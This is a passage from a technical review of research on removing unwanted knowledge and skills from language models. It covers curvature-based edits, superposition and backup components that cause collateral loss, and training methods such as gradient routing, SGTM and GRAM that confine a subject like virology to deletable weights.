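In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to stop OLMo-2 7B from reciting passages of its training data, but their edit also damaged its arithmetic. They looked for directions in the weights that the model uses for few texts.

Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage often has high curvature along a direction of its own, but averaging over many texts hides this. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and one passage has a curvature of 50 along a direction where the other texts have none. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and 0.05 along the passage's direction, which therefore looks almost flat.

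To estimate these averages for a weight matrix, Merullo and colleagues find the main directions v of its inputs and u of the gradients at its output. Each pair of directions defines one component of the matrix, with

average curvature of pair (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

where λᵢ measures the strength of the gradients along uᵢ, and μⱼ the strength of the inputs along vⱼ. They kept the pairs with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total and set the other components to zero. They did this to two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The edit needs no forget set, although they used memorised passages to choose the layers.

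The table compares this edit with Balanced Subnet, an existing method that trains a mask over individual MLP weights to remove a given set of memorised passages.

| Test | Before | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised web text recited exactly | 99.9% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9% | 16.1% | 60.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
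| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| True-or-false logic | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |

After the curvature edit, the model had lost much of its arithmetic and some of its facts, but it could still find answers in a text and work through logic problems. On a GSM8K problem about the total number of sheep in three cities, it wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220. The edit damaged its addition here without damaging its planning, so a maths score combines abilities that an edit can affect separately.

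Accuracy on rarely mentioned relations, such as which person runs a company, fell by as much as 78%, while accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed. A retain set of well-known facts would have missed most of this damage.

The edit shows that arithmetic relied on weight directions that most other text hardly uses. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the sums themselves, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions. In either case, arithmetic need not depend on the memorised passages, because the edit removed a whole range of directions at once, and recitation and arithmetic could use different ones within it. Balanced Subnet's results support this, since it nearly eliminated recitation of the web text while the GSM8K score fell by only 6.5 points. The separation was incomplete, though, because the model could still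 recite most of the quotations and its accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4% to 45.6%.

General damage probably explains part of the loss. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, and Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with other edits, not with removing random directions. But general damage would not easily explain why logic performance held up. The researchers also measured how strongly each task's activations lay along the flat directions, and tasks with more activity there tended to lose more. A developer could take this measurement before cutting, so it could help map what to spare.

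### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether skills separate. It covers 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to pick the 0.1% of MLP neurons that most supported each task, about 1,300 to 2,500 neurons depending on the model. They then tested the model on every other task while giving those neurons the activations they would have had on the altered prompt.

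| Neurons disturbed | Fall on other tasks of the same kind (points) | Fall on tasks of other kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The contrast was statistically significant for every kind of task except social reasoning. The control neurons were ones that matter for other kinds of task, which makes the comparison more demanding than one with random neurons, many of which may do little.

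Han and colleagues mapped a different part of language from AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that losing language units stopped everything. This explains why the two results seem to contradict each other. Patching between prompts such as "the key" and "the keys", which differ in one grammatical feature, cannot detect components that do the same thing on both. Those components probably include much of what the model uses to read. After the cut, the models of Han and colleagues made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their reasoning, so the ability to choose the right form of a word can be removed with little harm to reasoning, unlike the ability to understand a question.

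These figures overstate the effect of deleting the neurons, because activations from the altered prompt push the model towards a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero, which is closer to permanent removal. Formal reasoning scores then fell by only 6.2 points, compared with 32.9 with the altered prompt's activations. Zeroing was still selective, since scores on other kinds of tasks fell by 0.7 points, but most of the skill remained.

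Removing more of it would require a larger cut. The next table shows the results for the same model as the cut grew, again using activations from the altered prompt and averaging over all four kinds of task.

| Neurons disturbed | Same kind (points lost) | Other kinds (points lost) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

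Cutting 5% of neurons instead of 0.1% a little more than doubled the intended loss but multiplied the collateral loss by eight. The most important neurons for a skill are fairly specialised, and those further down the ranking are less so. Christ and colleagues excluded weights that other tasks need from their cut, but Han and colleagues did not do this with neurons, so a filtered cut might stay selective at larger sizes.

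### Neighbouring skills

Han and colleagues found that maths and coding tasks shared many more neurons than maths and physical reasoning tasks did, so removing coding would probably damage arithmetic too. Pochinkov and Schoots could have missed such damage because they measured the model's remaining abilities by its accuracy on general text. They also found that Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than coding as a whole was from general text.

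How separate skills are within a model may also depend on how capable the model is. In GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, Han and colleagues found only a broad division between language and everything else. The finer divisions appeared in the six larger models, so older experiments on small models may underestimate how selectively a developer could remove a skill from a current model.

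## Why shared and duplicated function causes collateral loss

Removing components from a network damages other abilities when those components also support them, and a map can fail to prevent this for several reasons. One neuron may serve several features. Two components may each be able to do the same job, so silencing either one alone has no visible effect. Or two subjects may use the same directions in activation space, in which case even a correct map shows no way to cut out one without damaging the other.

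### One neuron, several features

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, as described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, the features that overlap with it look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a non-linear function can filter out small errors.

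Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and read them back. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with each pointing to a corner of a pentagon.

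A neuron is one axis of such a space, so cutting it damages every feature whose direction lies partly along that axis. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Setting the first neuron to zero removes 64% of the first feature's squared length and 36% of the second's. But the two directions are at right angles, so projecting out (0.8, 0.6) removes the first feature completely and leaves the second intact. When features share neurons but their directions are at right angles, a map of those directions therefore makes it possible to remove one feature without damaging the others.

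This example involves no superposition, since there are as many dimensions as features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that mixed neurons alone don't prove superposition. Training can produce them by accident, even when the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shared spelling is another cause. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that the same word with different meanings consistently produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning. The effect was confined to at most 1% of the activation dimensions, and filtering it out made edits to the models' knowledge more selective.

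*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and its extent remains uncertain. Maps of directions also contain errors. Sparse autoencoders are the usual tool for finding the directions, and Shi and colleagues describe a test by Chanin and colleagues on an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", because a separate feature for the word "short" had absorbed the spelling information. Ablating the "short" feature lowered the score for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while ablating any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. Deleting the "begins with S" feature would therefore have left the ability in place for "short", and a developer who deleted the "short" feature would have damaged spelling without expecting to.

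### Components that stand in for each other

Suppose component A adds 4 to the logit of the right answer, and component B also adds 4, but only if A's signal is missing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model of this form.

| Component A | Component B | Logit of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4 |
| Off | On | 4 |
| On | Off | 4 |
| Off | Off | 0 |

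Silencing either A or B alone causes no loss, so a map made by single ablations gives both a score of zero, even though silencing them together causes a loss of 4.

To remove this answer, the developer has to cut both components, each of which may serve other abilities. The problem is worse when the developer wants to keep the answer, because the map marks both A and B as safe to cut, and a removal aimed at something else can cut both.

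Real networks contain such backups. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the 2022 paper that worked out how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, describes name mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. It also describes backup name movers, which normally do not do this but take over when researchers switch off the first group. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the backups compensate. Switching off the three main name movers lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Switching off both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

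McGrath and colleagues found compensation of this kind, which they named the Hydra effect, in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the answer, and some late MLPs that normally lower the logit of the model's top answer lowered it less. For the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so the drop measured after an ablation there would be less than a third of the layer's original contribution. Researchers had suspected that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

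The compensation is too irregular to correct for with a fixed multiplier. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. The amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so the model predicted better without the head. They estimate that perhaps 30% of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the model computes its output. Removing a head can shrink the activations overall, and normalisation then enlarges what remains, without any backup taking over.

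Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that backups wake up at all. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried over half of the effect. Instead of just switching these off, they varied the signal in steps and measured the contribution E of components further along. It followed

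E = a + γλ

where a and γ are constants for each component, and λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. With a = 1 and γ = −2, for example, a component contributes −1 in the intact network and +1 once the signal is gone. An ablation makes it look like a backup coming to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such components counterweights. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

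The size of γ also tended to match how closely the two components' weights aligned (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), so a developer might anticipate some compensation from the weights alone. But the researchers had chosen components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsehood, and they tested these four models on one task. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

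On either account, the developer can find the compensating components by mapping again after the first cut. Gong and colleagues measure each component's effect in the intact network and again with a chosen set of components removed, then rank components by how much the effect grows. In the table above, silencing B has an effect of 0 while A is on and 4 while A is off, so B's effect grows by 4. Silencing an irrelevant component has an effect of 0 both times. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's own behaviour in the intact network can always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. In GPT-2 small, their method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network.

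Mapping twice also takes far less computation than testing every combination. LLaMA3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form more than 520,000 pairs, while the second map needs only one more run per head for each prompt. But the researcher has to know the first set already, and the evidence for the method is weaker outside the documented backups. In 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the average rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried was only 0.12. In eight other models, however, adding the heads the method selected explained the models' behaviour better than adding the same number of random heads.

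Larger models may compensate less. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the indirect object task. For each model, it estimated the effect of switching off heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead. The smallest model recovered about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost. In the largest, the lead still fell by about 0.38 logits. Part of the reason is that the smallest model normally suppresses the right name by 1.1 logits, and this suppression can ease after damage, while the largest suppresses it by only 0.2.

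Single ablations should therefore understate a component's importance less in large models, at least on this task. But large models still have backups. In another test on the 12-billion-parameter model, ablation removed a contribution of 0.85 logits, and the output fell by 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues stopped selected backup heads from responding, the output fell by 0.88. There were 34 of these backup heads, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model, so a developer would have more of them to find.

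### Two subjects, one direction

Finer units and repeated mapping do not help if the target and a retained ability use the same direction. Let v be the direction a developer removes and u a retained feature, both of length 1, with an angle θ between them. The part of u along v has length cos θ, so removing v takes away a share cos²θ of u's squared length. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0.3, 0.954), the cosine is 0.3. Removal leaves (0, 0.954), whose squared length is 0.91, so the retained feature has lost 9% of its squared length. The loss would be 1% at a cosine of 0.1 and 49% at a cosine of 0.7.

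Small losses add up when the developer removes several directions. If u has a cosine of 0.3 with each of ten mutually perpendicular directions, it loses 90% when all ten are removed. In Elhage and colleagues' pentagon, removing one feature takes about 10% from each of its two neighbours and 65% from each of the other two.

Superposition makes some loss unavoidable. For d features of length 1 in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of all the squared cosines between different features:

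total squared overlap ≥ d(d − m) ÷ m

Dividing by d gives the average collateral loss from removing one feature, which is (d − m) ÷ m. With 40,960 features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 9, equivalent to wiping out nine other features. But if the overlap is spread evenly, each of the others loses only about 0.02%, which a network may easily tolerate. Serious damage is more likely when the overlap falls on a few features. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this argument for people and other entities. If the model represents two of them along similar directions, an update aimed at one also shifts the other.

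A developer who knows both directions can choose where the cost falls. Removing v takes 9% from the retained feature in the example. LOCUS does the reverse, protecting the retained feature and leaving 9% of the target's squared length in place. A third choice removes v completely and keeps u exactly as it was, by projecting at a slant. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, show that such a projection must stretch some other activations by a factor of at least

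1 ÷ √(1 − cos²θ)

This is 1.05 for a cosine of 0.3, 2.3 for 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. If the two directions lie on the same line, no such projection exists.

Squared length is not the same as performance, because later layers may not need all of a feature. Samanta and colleagues therefore also measured errors in a small network that stores 16 features in four dimensions, with features A and B pointing in opposite directions. Removing B's direction raised the average squared error on A from 0.020 to 0.046. Retraining only the output weights to suppress B left A's error unchanged, but it also left B in the representation. Before this suppression, the network ranked an input containing B above one without it 85% of the time. Suppression lowered the figure to 50%, the same as guessing, but restoring a single number, B's output bias, brought it back to 82%.

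In language models, the evidence on overlap has mostly been correlational. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact was connected to other facts. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After a form of gradient ascent, the correlation reversed in all eight combinations of model and subject, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so well-connected facts were somewhat less likely to survive. This is plausibly because gradient ascent repeatedly disturbs the weights that these facts share. But the method was supposed to remove all the facts tested, so their loss was not collateral. Well-connected facts may also have differed from the others in other ways, such as how often they appeared in training.

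### Six models with more or less separation

Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share structure inside a network. Testing whether it causes collateral loss requires varying it while keeping the texts and the unlearning method the same. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, using six models of 254 million parameters each.

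All six models were trained on English Wikipedia. Biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text, was the knowledge to be removed later. Articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment counted as neighbouring subjects, and everything else was the retain set. A technique that steers biology into a small set of weights was used for none of the training in one model, the last 20% in another, and so on up to all of it.

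Wybitul and colleagues checked whether this had separated biology from the other subjects by averaging the last layer's activations over each of 1,024 passages per group and comparing the groups. On three measures, biology moved further from the other subjects as the share of special training rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models divide roughly into three entangled and three separated ones.

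They then used three methods to make every model forget biology, none of which used any information about the earlier training. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, most strongly for the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while training on the retain set. Weight divergence regularisation also trains on the retain set, but it drives the weights away from their original values and uses no biology text. The third method was RMU. They ran each method five times at each of four to six settings and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. The table compares the most separated models with the one that had only ordinary training.

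| Unlearning method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times lower, within the margin of error | Slightly lower, within the margin of error |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

The result for weighted gradient ascent is the most convincing. The models split into the same two groups as before, and the model with ordinary training lost the most at every level of forgetting. RMU did only about a hundredth as much damage as weight divergence regularisation to begin with, so a fourfold reduction is small in absolute terms. The model with 20% special training also broke the pattern under RMU by doing about as well as the separated models.

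Neighbouring subjects are a harder test because they resemble biology most and no method protected them directly by training on them. The special training had moved them away from biology too, but only about two-thirds as far as the retain set. The fourfold reduction under weighted gradient ascent is encouraging because ordinary unlearning often does unnoticed harm to these subjects. For RMU, Wybitul and colleagues think the losses may have been too small to rank the models.

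The researchers caution that the training may have changed properties of the models besides entanglement. One candidate is location, because steering biology into a few weights changes both where the knowledge is and how much it shares with the rest. Lee and colleagues found no clear benefit from confining unlearning to the true location, which makes location a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. There was also only one model at each level of special training, so the five runs measure variation in unlearning but not in training. The models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured the loss on text rather than answers to questions.

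Even so, this is better evidence than the correlations, because the texts and methods stayed the same while the models changed. Together with Lee and colleagues' result, it suggests that collateral loss depends more on what else shares the unwanted knowledge's structure than on where that knowledge is.

### Overlap that no map can remove

A better map can help whenever some description of the network separates the two functions. It can do so when neurons mix perpendicular features, and also when the network has backups, though finding those takes extra runs. When the two functions use overlapping directions, a map only partly helps, because the developer can choose which function is damaged but cannot avoid the damage without stretching other activations.

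When a layer represents two features along the same line, no map of that layer can separate them. In Samanta and colleagues' network, features A and B contribute only the difference between their strengths to the activation. An input with A at 0.3 and no B produces the same activation as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. No method that reads only this activation can distinguish the two inputs, so no edit to the activation can treat them differently.

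The same limit applies when two abilities need the same knowledge. For example, facts about how viruses infect cells can matter for both weapons and vaccines. A map can show how large the overlap is before the developer cuts, and a large overlap may be reason enough to accept a weaker removal. Reducing the overlap requires changing how the network represents the two subjects, as the special training did in Wybitul and colleagues' models, but this would not help where both abilities rely on the same fact.

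## Assigning a capability to known weights during training

To separate biology from other subjects, Wybitul and colleagues used a technique that reserves some of a network's weights for one subject before training begins. Developers usually use this technique to remove an unwanted subject. They train the network to store the subject in the reserved weights, then set those weights to zero, so they never have to search for it. Surgeons have no equivalent, because nobody can choose where speech will develop in a child's brain.

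A simpler way to keep a subject out of a network is data filtering, which leaves the relevant text out of the training data. Researchers usually treat filtering as the standard that other kinds of removal should match, since a network cannot retain what it never saw. But filters miss some of the text they target and flag some that is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its target, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training text. A developer who also wants an unfiltered version for trusted users has to train a second network.

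### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to control which parts of a network learn from which text. They replace an activation a with

m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient during the backward pass. The two parts always add up to a, so the network's output doesn't depend on the mask m. If m is 1, the weights that produced the activation learn from the example as usual. If m is 0, they learn nothing through that activation.

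In one test, researchers trained a 303-million-parameter transformer on web text. Wherever the next token was "California", they let gradients through only one dimension of the activations in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had routed none of these. They call this absorption, meaning that the reserved part of the network also learns material related to the labelled examples.

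Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Cloud's team trained a model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the fifth of them that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They added neurons to the model, routed selected tokens from the forest stories to these neurons, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair it. Routing removed more of the capability than filtering did when only some of the forest stories had labels, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When all of them had labels, the filtered model resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

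A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, shows how serious that damage can be. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was greater outside the target. They then trained the model for 32 steps on general text and retrained it on two virology passages. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on general text, so the removal was selective only after repair, and its effect was small.

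### Which examples update which weights

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM) that does less harm to the rest of the network. The developer reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | On | Reserved only |
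| Labelled as something else | Off | All others |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

On text labelled as unwanted, the network predicts the next token with all its weights, and training computes a gradient for each weight. The developer sets the gradients of the unreserved weights to zero before the update. Cloud and colleagues instead block gradients at the activations. This also alters the gradients for weights in earlier layers and still lets unwanted text change some weights outside the reserved region.

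Switching off the reserved weights on other text trains the network to work without them. If they were always on, the rest of the network could learn to depend on them, and deleting them would damage all the network's capabilities, as may have happened in the virology test.

Training a model to work without the assigned weights may matter more than knowing where they are. Lee and colleagues gained almost nothing by confining unlearning to the weights that held the target facts, but they had not trained their models to work without those weights, and they retrained the weights instead of deleting them. *LACUNA* used similar masks to assign personal data to known weights but let general text change the same weights, so deleting them would probably have removed other knowledge too.

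### How unlabelled examples reach the reserved weights

An unlabelled biology passage can update the reserved weights more than the others, even though nothing forces it to. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this happens in three stages. Labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights. Those features also respond to unlabelled text on the same subject and reduce the network's error on it. The rest of the network then has less error to correct, so it learns less from that text.

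Suppose a network needs a score of 4 to predict a biology term. The score is a + b, where a comes from an ordinary weight and b from a reserved one. Both start at 0, and each update on unlabelled text raises them equally until the score reaches 4.

| Training | Final a | Final b | Score after deleting b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Labelled text raises b to 3, then unlabelled text | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
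| Filtering: no labelled text, no reserved weight | 4 | None | 4 |

With filtering, everything learned from the passages the filter misses goes into the ordinary weight. A real network would learn less from those few passages, but all of it would still go into weights the developer intends to keep.

To measure this leakage, Shilov's team trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed its Spanish capability. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

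Cloud and colleagues also examined the mechanism directly by running a trained model with no masks. Spanish text produced gradients mainly in the reserved weights, and English text mainly in the others. They found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that gives each subject its own MLPs, which indirectly supports the mechanism. Only one subject's MLPs take part in each DEMix prediction, so reserved features cannot reduce the error on unlabelled text.

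SGTM caused some collateral loss here too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the final model predicted English about as well as a model trained on filtered data that had completed only 80% of its training.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English Wikipedia. It had 254 million parameters, the same number as the models of Wybitul and colleagues. They used an automatic classifier to label articles, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each block for biology. They treated 90% of the articles not labelled as biology as unlabelled, because an article on medicine or farming can contain biology.

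The experiment compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter dropped the biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Each result was expressed as a compute penalty. If a model predicts a kind of text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 38% less compute, its penalty on that text is 38%. The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on all other text.

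| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the researchers kept total compute fixed, so the filtered models received more training on the remaining text. Elsewhere in the paper, SGTM's general penalty is 6%.

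SGTM removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter, but it did over five times as much damage to neighbouring subjects as the weak filter. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare whole training runs, and at any given loss on neighbouring subjects, SGTM had removed more biology. But this compares the finished SGTM model with filtered models partway through training, which a developer would have little reason to release. The weak filter looks better unless the small extra amount of biology that SGTM removed matters a great deal.

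The case against ordinary unlearning is stronger. The researchers retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training set contained about 137 million biology tokens, and relearning the whole subject after SGTM took about two-thirds as many. Relearning after RMU took only a seventh as long. SGTM's damage to general performance could have slowed relearning, so the researchers also retrained models that had been trained on filtered data and stopped early at a similar general loss. In that comparison, the SGTM model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests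 that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

But the SGTM model had learned little biology even before the deletion. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85%, so it would be of little use to a trusted biologist. When the researchers reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared weights, the penalty before deletion fell to 30%, and the penalty after deletion was 88%. This made the full model better at biology but the removal somewhat weaker.

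### One module for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, wanted one network that could serve users with different permissions. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small MLP for each sensitive subject beside every ordinary MLP. The layer's output is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, E₁ is the ordinary MLP, and each m is 1 if that subject's module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer removes a subject by setting its m to 0 or deleting its module.

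When the network trains on a virology example, the ordinary MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from the example, while the rest of the network learns from it only with a set probability (0.5 in the main experiment). On general text, the developer switches on a randomly chosen module a fifth of the time, so that the network works with or without modules.

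Raising the probability that sensitive text updates the shared weights makes the network better at the sensitive subject but makes that capability harder to remove. A test on children's stories measured this with a compute ratio, where 1 means the model predicts the text as well as an ordinary model and 0.5 means as well as the ordinary model halfway through training. Raising the probability from 0 to 1 increased the score from 0.88 to 1.04 on retained topics and from 0.69 to 0.89 on removed topics.

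The next table gives average compute ratios from the main comparison on the same stories, in models with about 26 million parameters. The researchers chose four topics and removed either three or all four at a time. MaxEnt is an ordinary unlearning method. The LoRA method first trains a model on general text, then adds a separate adapter for each topic.

| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
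|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even models trained on filtered data score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because much of what they learn from other children's stories helps them predict stories on the missing topics. GRAM scores within 0.02 of filtering in every column. Given a prompt about a boy woken by a strange whirring sound, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

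Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA again came close to filtering on general, retained and removed text. Retraining undid most of the removal by MaxEnt. But this attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than in the SGTM test, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would withstand a determined attacker.

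Filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM produced all five in one run with the same compute as a single ordinary model. The saving depends on the number of versions, so a developer who wants just one model without virology saves no compute over filtering. LoRA needs equally little compute, but GRAM may have an advantage over it in combining subjects. With all four GRAM modules on, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, while LoRA adapters interfered with one another. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and matching them with filtering would require 16 models.

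GRAM also worked better than filtering and LoRA when labels were missing. In models with 400 million parameters, the researchers removed half the labels and let unlabelled text update every module. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, while GRAM's general score was only slightly lower than theirs (0.96 against 0.99). This is the best evidence for reserving weights instead of filtering. However, the researchers removed labels without regard to content, and a real classifier may consistently miss one kind of dangerous text. The California test suggests that absorption can extend to related unlabelled text, but nobody has shown that it would compensate for such consistent misses.

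### Results at larger sizes

The researchers repeated the comparison in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, always retaining virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the gap between retained and removed subjects widened as the models grew, and retraining recovered less.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology rose well above the trend. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from different kinds of text. In a separate test with 200 million parameters, the same change raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected removal. Retention therefore depends heavily on how developers implement GRAM's training. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters each come from a single run.

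The compute ratio can make the trend look safer than it is, because it measures each model against an ordinary model of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer therefore cannot tell from a falling ratio whether a larger model stays below a fixed level of danger, such as giving useful help with a virus.

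### Six million removable articles

A separate module for each subject becomes impractical if the developer may have to remove any of several million documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) therefore let sources share removable neurons in different combinations. In each layer of their 1-billion-parameter model, 500 MLP neurons are always active, and each Wikipedia article activates another 100 from a pool of 8,000. A random number generator seeded with the article's title picks the 100.

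Both kinds of neuron learn from every article, since the method uses no gradient masks, but the always-active neurons also receive conflicting updates from all the other articles. An article's own neurons receive fewer conflicting updates, so they learn its particular facts first and leave little error for the always-active neurons to correct. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the always-active neurons because each of those articles reinforces them there.

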